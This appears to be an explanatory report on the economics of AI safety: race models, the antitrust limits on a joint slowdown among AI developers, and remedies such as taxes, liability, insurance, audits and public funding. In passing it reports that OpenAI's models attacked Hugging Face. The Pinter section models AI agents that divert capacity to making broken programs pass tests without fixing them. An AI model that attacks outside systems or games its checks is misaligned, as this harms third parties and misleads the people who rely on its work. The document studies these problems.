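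The models also differ in whether developers can reward each other's restraint. In Gan's model, a promise to slow down doesn't hold, because each developer gains by breaking it and nobody can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer can slow down for as long as the other does, and race if the other starts racing. Participants in the experiment tended to follow their rival's last move, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better. But they saw every move immediately, whereas an AI developer may not learn about a rival's unreleased model for months.

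Better safety research can make developers race faster or make pacing easier to sustain, depending on the model. When safety research becomes 25% more productive in Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%, but developers respond by racing faster, which raises it to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because developers that keep level with safety give up less growth. The results differ because safety research makes every speed less dangerous in Gan's model, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the speed at which developers can advance without danger.

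Both models assume that safety improves with time, even if developers slow down. In Gan's baseline, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only expose people to dangerous AI systems for longer, and developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety researchers can't make progress without access to more capable systems, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest for some kinds of safety work, a slowdown would reduce the danger by less than these models imply.

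## Is an agreement among AI developers to slow down a remedy or a cartel?

If developers hurry because their rivals do, all of them might gain by agreeing to slow down. But competition (antitrust) law forbids most agreements among rivals to compete less, because they usually harm customers. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

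### From an open letter to a lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

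On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight summarises the essay's three steps.

1. Each leading developer lets independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to development. For instance, a model that reached a certain level of hacking skill would have to pass safety checks before its developer could continue. They might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.
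3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. For the second, he wanted the government to mediate or to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

The heads of three rivals replied publicly the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. He later said that companies needn't wait for an exemption. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

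On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies largely reached an illegal agreement to slow down on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

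President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these terms limits the speed of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

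The subscribers' case has so far produced only procedural rulings. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. Four days earlier, nonprofit groups had asked a California state court for the opposite remedy, a freeze on the development of advanced AI at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) discusses a second essay by Amodei, which lists five elements that he believes any effective AI law should contain.

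### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court won't hear arguments about their benefits. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

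Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a cut in output. Companies that promised to slow down together would look much worse than companies that invested jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable.

Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Antitrust law therefore doesn't measure total surplus as economists do. If the dye makers in earlier sections formed a cartel, the fishery downstream might gain more than the dye makers' customers lost, as Buchanan's argument about polluting monopolists implies, but the dye makers couldn't use the fishery's gain as a defence.

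The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff receives only its actual losses instead of three times as much. The protection doesn't generally extend to limits on what the partners research elsewhere. It could cover a shared safety laboratory, but probably not a promise by its members to train smaller models.

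The closest model for threat reports is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical matters such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. It doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate output, capabilities or release dates.

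Guidance of this kind protects companies less than an exemption, which only Congress can create. The agencies use it to explain when they intend to sue, but subscribers and state governments can still bring their own cases. Informal approval from the White House is no safer. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices had no immunity, even if federal officials had known about their programme and approved of it.

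Antitrust officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations doubt that AI companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

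These officials were mostly discussing safety work in general, and their assurances don't cover a joint limit on speed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts mostly rejected an antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One expert objected to balancing competition against safety at all, because antitrust agencies have no expertise in safety and would soon have to consider every other social goal. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and doesn't say how many members held each view.

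### The developers' argument

The employees' letter describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that don't, and the danger from those rivals remains. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three developers achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. On this view, the subscribers' lawyers are asking for individual responsibility where it can't work.

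Developers also argue that time is short. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that companies should work together voluntarily because laws can take too long to pass.

The subscribers answer that competition already gives companies a reason to act responsibly. The Indian Express uses four carmakers to illustrate their distinction between acting alone and agreeing with rivals. Each carmaker can decide to add a safety feature before it launches a new model, but the four are not allowed to agree that none of them will build a faster car. But competition mainly rewards safety that customers notice, so this answer is weak for a disaster that would also hurt people who aren't customers.

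Subscribers themselves might gain from a slowdown, even if it deprived each of them of improvements worth $10 a month for a year. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the $120 loss is worth bearing if the delay lowers a subscriber's risk of death by more than one in 83,000. Nobody knows whether a slowdown would lower the risk that much, and a court may decide that the question is irrelevant to competition in the market for AI subscriptions.

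### The charge of protecting incumbents

The French AI company Mistral accused some established companies of seeking rules that favour them over their competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes how this could work. A company first accepts a costly duty itself, then asks the state to impose the same duty on its rivals. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The article also cites Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could then sell illegal alcohol. The article argues that in AI the same company plays both parts.

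Outside evaluation could be such a duty. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years ($200 million a year) to act as an evaluator. That would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half for one that earns $400 million. A small developer would presumably need less evaluation, and a rule could exempt models below a certain capability, so the size of the barrier depends on the rule's details.

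The same article raises concerns about the future of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic has said it never advocated banning them (Willison, 2026). A rule could still exclude them unintentionally, for example by requiring a developer to monitor every use of its model.

A cartel and a genuine safety agreement both need to restrain outsiders, because otherwise customers would switch to companies outside the cartel, and the danger would move to developers who hadn't signed the safety agreement. So when developers ask the government to bind everyone, the request doesn't reveal their motive. The terms they propose would be better evidence, including whether small companies get exemptions and whether the limits end once safety has caught up.

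### How long a delay would developers choose?

An agreement can lower risk and still be a bad bargain for society. Suppose rival developers would release a new generation of models today, and an agreement would delay it by *m* months. At first, delay would lower the expected losses from a disaster by $24 billion a month. This saving would fall by $1 billion with each month of delay, so delay beyond two years would not reduce expected losses further. Developers would bear a quarter of the losses from a disaster. Each month of delay would cost them $2 billion in profit and cost customers $10 billion.

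1. Together, the developers do best to wait until their quarter of the monthly saving equals their own monthly cost. This is where (24 − *m*)/4 = 2, so *m* = 16.
2. Total surplus is largest where the whole saving equals the whole cost. This is where 24 − *m* = 12, so *m* = 12.
3. A delay of *m* months up to two years adds 12*m* − *m*²/2 billion dollars to total surplus. That is $64 billion at 16 months and $72 billion at 12.

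The table adds two cases. In the last one, developers save so much by not having to keep up with each other that delay raises their profits.

| Effect of each month's delay on developers | Customers' loss per month | Delay the developers choose | Best delay | Surplus gained at the developers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lose $2 billion** | $10 billion | 16 months | 12 months | $64 billion |
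| **Lose $2 billion** | $3 billion | 16 months | 19 months | $176 billion |
| **Gain $1 billion** | $13 billion | No end | 12 months | Zero at two years, then a growing loss |

Developers wait too long if their share of the benefit from delay exceeds their share of its cost. In the first row, they get 25% of the benefit and bear 17% of the cost, so they wait too long. In the second row, they bear 40% of the cost and end the delay too early. Both agreements are still much better than no delay. In the third row, the agreement is a cartel that incidentally makes people safer for a while.

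The third case is plausible because AI companies spend huge sums to keep up with each other. A joint limit on training would let all of them spend less without losing ground. Subscribers would have reason to be suspicious if the companies kept prices the same and paid the savings to shareholders, and less reason if they spent the money on safety research.

### The carmakers' agreement

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

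Their cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Injecting more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so. The Commission's decision against them was its first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, since the companies had not fixed prices or divided markets.

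The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation: standardising the opening for filling the tank, discussing quality standards for AdBlue and jointly developing dosing software. These projects made the technology cheaper or easier to use and left each company free to clean exhaust more thoroughly than its rivals.

The carmakers' deal held back a technology that protected outsiders, whereas a joint limit on AI development would hold back one that may endanger them. The deal is therefore weak evidence on whether a speed limit is harmful. It is more relevant to safety standards, because AI developers could also agree not to exceed the minimum.

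### Threat data, test standards and a speed limit

| | Threat data | Common test standards | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains from lower risk?** | Developers and likely targets | Customers and outsiders | Everyone, if delay improves safety |
| **Who loses from slower products?** | Almost nobody | Customers, if tests delay releases | Customers, perhaps heavily |
| **Does the developers' interest match society's?** | Mostly | Only partly, since they may prefer easy tests | Only by coincidence |
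| **Could it shut out entrants?** | Yes, if only members get reports | Yes, if tests are costly | Yes, if newcomers can't catch up |

The case for cooperation is strongest for threat data, and the 2014 statement already supports much of it. The main risk is that a report reveals more than the threat. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can break into a certain kind of server, its rivals also learn how advanced that model is. A report can usually describe the attack and the defence without mentioning the model or its release date. An exchange could also admit any developer that can keep reports secure, so that membership isn't limited to the largest companies.

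Common test standards save developers from each having to invent their own tests, and they help customers compare models. But the standard must be a minimum that developers are free to exceed. Suppose three developers agree to test every model for at least 100 hours, and one of them wants to attract cautious customers by testing for 150. The agreement does no harm if that developer can do the extra testing and advertise it. If all three promise not to exceed 100 hours, they have repeated the carmakers' agreement. An outside body could write the standard, with small developers and the public represented, so that the largest companies don't choose tests that only they can afford.

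A speed limit could bring the largest gain in safety, but it carries the most antitrust risk and is the hardest to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963 covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators would help, but only at companies that admit them.

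Developers can slow down to some extent without an agreement. American law lets each developer watch its rivals and set its own pace in response, as long as they don't coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can be enough when the danger is serious and developers quickly notice if a rival speeds up. Evaluators could publish whether each developer keeps its own commitments, which would help developers trust each other's restraint without making promises to each other. Developers would still need to be careful in their announcements, because a public offer to slow down if others do can look like an invitation to collude.

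If each developer would speed up regardless of what the others did, as in Gan's model, only a binding limit would slow them down. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes options ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a law that requires developers to stop when tests find dangerous capabilities. It lists antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The legal requirement would avoid most of that problem, because developers would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their rivals. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

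A government setting the limit could consider customers and outsiders. In the first row of the earlier table, it could choose 12 months instead of 16. But it would depend on the developers for much of its information about the danger. They would have reason to exaggerate the danger in the first and third rows, where they want a longer delay than is best for society, and to understate it in the second.

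## Which corrections have been proposed or adopted for AI safety goods?

A legal limit on speed would do little for most other shared safety goods. It wouldn't fund published research, for example, or make a careless developer protect its model weights. For those goods, researchers and governments have turned to taxes, liability, insurance, private overseers and public funding. Most of these remain proposals, but California and Illinois passed laws on outside audits in 2026.

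### What a government could tax

A Pigouvian tax would make a developer pay for the danger it creates for others, but a government can't measure that danger, so it has to tax something it can measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several candidates.

| What the government taxes | What the tax reaches | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens (pieces of text a model processes) or paid requests to a model** | Use of AI services | It misses the training of new models, and customers may build their own |
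| **Purchases of data-centre computing** | Training and use | Developers with their own data centres escape unless the tax covers internal use |
| **Data centres' electricity and water** | Training and use | AI is hard to separate from other computing |
| **Unusually high profits** | The most successful developers | The bill doesn't depend on how safely they behave |

Of these, computing power is the most closely tied to dangerous development, but a tax on it applies to safety tests at the same rate as training. Suppose a developer spends $90 million on computing power for training and $10 million on computing power for safety tests. A 10% tax adds $10 million to its costs. If the developer can't train a competitive model with less computing power, it can recover the money by dropping the tests. An exemption for safety work would prevent this, but developers could then label capability work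 as safety work.

The agency also needs an estimate of the harm to set the rate. If training a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the right charge is $100 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, it is $10 billion. Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. They also discuss lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but developers may learn to pass the benchmark without making the model safer.

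Companies can move computing to places with lower taxes. This matters less for a tax on local water use, because the water shortage moves with the data centre, but a dangerous model trained abroad is just as dangerous to the taxing country.

A tax can raise money for safety even if it is a poor way to change behaviour. As in the dye example, a tax on profits leaves a firm's choices unchanged, but the revenue could pay for inspectors or research. Faivre and Cen add that a tax has a political advantage because Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority. But the government may spend the revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for safety.

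### The same charge can help in one industry and hurt in another

The effect of a tax also depends on how the rest of the economy responds. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that give AI agents computing capacity but can't control how the agents use it. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and a task that earns it a score but is worthless to the owner, such as getting a broken program to pass a test without fixing it. The more capacity agents divert to that task, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes.

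With one industry, firms install too much capacity.

1. When all firms add capacity, they compete for the same workers, and wages rise.
2. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable. Agents care partly about profit, so they divert more of the new capacity than each firm expected.
3. Extra diversion makes a common loss more likely. Agents then expect useful work to earn less, and they divert still more.

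Each firm is too small to affect wages or the common risk, so it ignores all three steps. In Pinter's example, the best amount of capacity is about 14% below what firms choose.

The result can change when people use the products of two industries together, such as software and devices. In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. If device makers add capacity, software becomes scarce relative to devices. The price of software rises, so useful software work pays better and software agents move capacity back to it. Total diversion falls, even though device agents divert some of their new capacity.

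The table shows the effect of introducing a small charge on capacity, per unit of charge. The government returns the revenue to households.

| | Charge on software firms | Charge on device firms | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software capacity** | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| **Device capacity** | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| **Total capacity diverted** | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
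| **Human welfare** | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

A charge on device firms lowers welfare because it shrinks the industry whose growth keeps software agents at work. A government that can't tell the industries apart would do better to charge both, which raised welfare in all 27 variations of the agents' rewards that Pinter tried. The gain from a common charge of 10% of the average cost of adding capacity is small, equivalent to a 0.047% rise in consumption.

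In this reversal, about 94% of the benefit of expanding the device industry comes from the effect of prices on useful production, and only about 6% comes from lower risk. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other. Pinter chose the numbers for illustration and warns that setting real tax rates for each industry would require precise measurements. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt simple claims that a tax on computing power must help, but it can't reliably show which industries to tax.

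### When damages exceed what a developer can pay

Liability requires less knowledge in advance than a tax, because a court can measure the harm after it happens. But damages can't fully deter a developer if the harm could exceed its assets. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe by thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the risks, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody adopted further precautions. These estimates are opinions about events with little precedent, but they suggest that very large liability claims are worth planning for.

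Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets plans a release that could cause $100 billion of harm. The developer can skip extra testing, run basic tests or run thorough ones. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars.

| | Cost of tests | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under liability | Developer's expected cost if fully insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
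| **No extra tests** | 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| **Basic tests** | 100 | 1% | 1,100 | 300 | 1,100 |
| **Thorough tests** | 400 | 0.5% | 900 | 500 | 900 |

Thorough tests are best for society. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so moving from basic to thorough tests costs it $300 million and saves it only $100 million in expected damages. It therefore chooses basic tests. This cap on its losses also makes the release too cheap for the developer. If the release would earn it $600 million and benefit nobody else, the developer goes ahead, although even the safest version costs society $900 million.

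The last column assumes that the law requires insurance for the full $100 billion, and that the insurer sees which tests the developer runs and charges a premium equal to the expected claims. The developer then chooses thorough tests. If the insurer can't see the tests and charges every developer the same premium, the developer saves money by running none. The chance of disaster is then 2%, twice what it would be with liability alone. Economists call this moral hazard.

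### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' pressure on customers to reduce risk outweighs moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects evidence on both sides from other industries. Some insurers have inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have set premiums too low to win business, or helped customers hide information.

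The article concludes that insurance helps most where an accident would be catastrophic and hurt outsiders, because customers already push firms to fix faults in their products. For AI, it recommends requiring a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet this requirement through an insurer it alone owned. A broad requirement to insure against routine losses would do less good.

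A single insurer would have no rival to undercut it, so it would have less reason to set premiums too low. But it would have market power, and a mutual run by the largest developers could charge newcomers too much or refuse them cover. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research.

American nuclear power is the best-known precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute, up to about $166 million for each of their reactors. This brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability.

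The pool gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because they also feared stricter regulation and the loss of public trust. But the cap on liability leaves much of the original problem in place, because an accident can cost more than the cap. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost more than $150 billion.

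AI has far fewer firms to share a loss. If six developers split $100 billion equally, each would owe about $16.7 billion. Insurers would have to set premiums without a record of past AI catastrophes. Insurance would not deter a developer from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Private overseers under licence

A regulator may lack the skill to test advanced models, while developers have a conflict of interest if they test their own. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative. The government would decide what AI companies must achieve, such as keeping risk below a maximum level, and license private overseers to work out how to check it. Each company would have to hire a licensed overseer.

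This reduces the technical knowledge the government needs. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that the government itself would still have to do things such as choose the goals, decide who is liable for harm and withdraw licences from bad overseers. They expect courts, insurers and large customers to favour developers that pass such checks. They add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is responsible for it.

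The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient overseer. Suppose an overseer that ignores faults attracts four extra customers, each worth $2 million a year in profit. If its licence is worth $50 million in future profit, leniency is profitable unless the government has at least a 16% chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence. To catch overseers that often, the government must check some of their work, which requires the expertise it hoped to do without.

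The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, expects competition to make overseers more reliable because those that give poor assurances will lose credibility and then money. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private oversight that works. But before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The sellers of the securities chose and paid the agencies, while investors bore the losses. Competition is more likely to favour strict overseers if they are chosen by the people a false assurance would harm.

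Field evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Auditors hired by the factories often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke, so random checks might catch fewer false reports.

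### What California and Illinois enacted

California's governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, the bill creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost to the state of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill.

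The other law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest. A developer may pay the organisation that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result.

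SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts of the bill. At one stage, it would have made courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification, but also made a certificate from a lenient overseer more valuable.

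The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has written with Hadfield in favour of such organisations.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

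According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer must also write and publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer follows an undemanding plan. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results, which should help outsiders notice a weak plan or a superficial audit.

Both laws only partly match Hadfield and Clark's proposal. California will recognise qualified overseers but not require anyone to use them, while Illinois requires an audit but leaves the developer to hire the auditor.

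The Illinois law addresses another shared good, information about incidents, by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents rather than leaving reporting voluntary. The state still needs a way to learn about incidents that a company hides. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels to do it.

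An overseer can depend on a developer that does not pay it. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A small institute that needs such help again may be reluctant to offend the company. SB 813 directs the state to consider whether an overseer depends on the company it assesses, but provides no money for an alternative.

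### Paying for research and evaluation

Public money suits goods that their producers can't charge for, especially published research. In the United States, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Faivre and Cen report that the institute requested $73 million for 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. These sums are small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation costs $200 million a year, twenty times the maximum set aside for the American testing centre in 2026.

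Grants have the advantage of paying researchers before they know whether their work will succeed. But the agency that awards them must choose whom to fund, and it may choose badly or favour projects that mainly make AI more capable.

With a prize, the agency only needs to recognise success. Suppose five teams could each spend $1 million trying to develop a method for detecting hidden flaws in models, each with a 30% chance of success. If all five try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. Each team has about a 17% chance of winning, so the prize must be about $6 million to cover their costs on average. The agency then expects to pay $5 million, the same as if it had given each team a $1 million grant. But with a prize, the teams bear the risk of losing their money, which a university group may be unable to afford.

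Prizes have worked for some technical problems close to AI safety. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the three winners of a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers could plant flaws in advance and count how many each system repaired, but success is much harder to define for a method meant to keep future AI systems under control.

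A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The same approach would suit the $12 million suite of safety tests. The suite is worth $16 million to the three developers, but no single access fee could cover its cost. An agency could promise $13 million for a suite that meets its standard and then let everyone use it. The firm that built the suite would make a $1 million profit, and the agency wouldn't need to know the firm's costs.

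If raising the money through taxes wasted 40 cents per dollar, the purchase would lower total surplus by $1.2 million. It would then be worthwhile only if the added safety for people outside the three companies were worth at least that much. The agency could avoid much of the waste by charging the developers a fixed fee, as the United States does with tobacco companies to help pay for their regulation. The agency also has to specify the test suite well enough that a firm can't meet the standard with a useless one. If publication would ruin the tests, the agency can buy the suite and run it on its own servers.

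### Caps and cheaper computing power

A cap on the computing power used to train a model addresses the race between developers more directly than funding does, because it applies to all of them. A cap is better than a tax if the danger rises sharply beyond some threshold. The government must estimate that threshold and count the chips in use, and developers abroad would have to obey the cap too.

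A fixed cap also weakens over time. If the computing power needed for a given result halves each year, then after three years a training run at the cap achieves what once took eight times as much. The government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. Letting developers trade permits could reduce the cost of complying, but a few large buyers and sellers could move the price, as in Hahn's permit market.

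Changing the price of computing power has less predictable effects. In 2023, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled developers that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. They found that when developers are alike, raising the price makes AI safer only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does.

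To see roughly why, suppose danger depends on performance divided by safety, and a higher price makes every developer buy half as much computing power for both performance and safety.

| | Performance falls by | Safety falls by | Performance relative to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance depends more on computing power** | 40% | 20% | Falls by 25% |
| **Safety depends more on computing power** | 20% | 40% | Rises by 33% |

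A tax on computing power reduces the danger in the first case, and a subsidy would reduce it in the second by making safety work cheaper.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful and still stay ahead. But the government must choose the winner and accept the resulting market power. Smaller subsidies are riskier. Helping a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals can make a disaster more likely.

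In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' later model, the effect of extra resources on the chance of disaster depends instead on the size of the market. In both models, the same subsidy can help or harm.

A subsidy limited to safety work avoids some of these problems but can replace money the developer would have spent anyway. If a developer already planned to spend $30 million on computing power for safety and receives $20 million of it free, it can move $20 million of its own budget to capability research. Outside researchers with no capability projects are safer recipients if they publish their results.

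### Which instrument for which good

The next table matches each instrument to the goods it suits best. "Theory only" marks instruments with no direct evidence on whether they make AI safer.

| Instrument | Goods it suits | What the government must know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax on computing power** | Restraint in development speed | The harm from each extra unit, and how firms will respond | Theory only |
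| **Liability** | Security of model weights and other care to prevent accidents a developer can pay for | Who caused the harm and how large it was | Long use in other industries; theory only for AI catastrophes |
| **Compulsory insurance** | Care to prevent accidents larger than a developer can pay for | Whether insurers check their customers | Mixed results in other industries; theory only for AI |
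| **Licensed overseers and audits** | Means of verifying claims | Whether overseers are strict | A field experiment on pollution audits; the AI laws are too new to judge |
| **Duty to report** | Incident and threat reports | Which incidents companies are hiding | Too new to judge for AI |
| **Grants** | Published safety research | Which projects are promising | Programmes exist, but their effect on AI risk is unknown |
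| **Prizes** | Breakthroughs that are easy to recognise | How to define success | A contest in software repair; theory only for controlling advanced AI |
| **Purchase commitments** | Evaluation methods | What a good product is worth and how to test its quality | Used for vaccines; theory only for AI |
| **Cap on computing power** | Restraint in development speed | The dangerous level, and who has the chips | Theory only |
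| **Subsidy for computing power** | Safety research, if researchers publish it | How performance and safety each respond to computing power | Theory only, and the models disagree |
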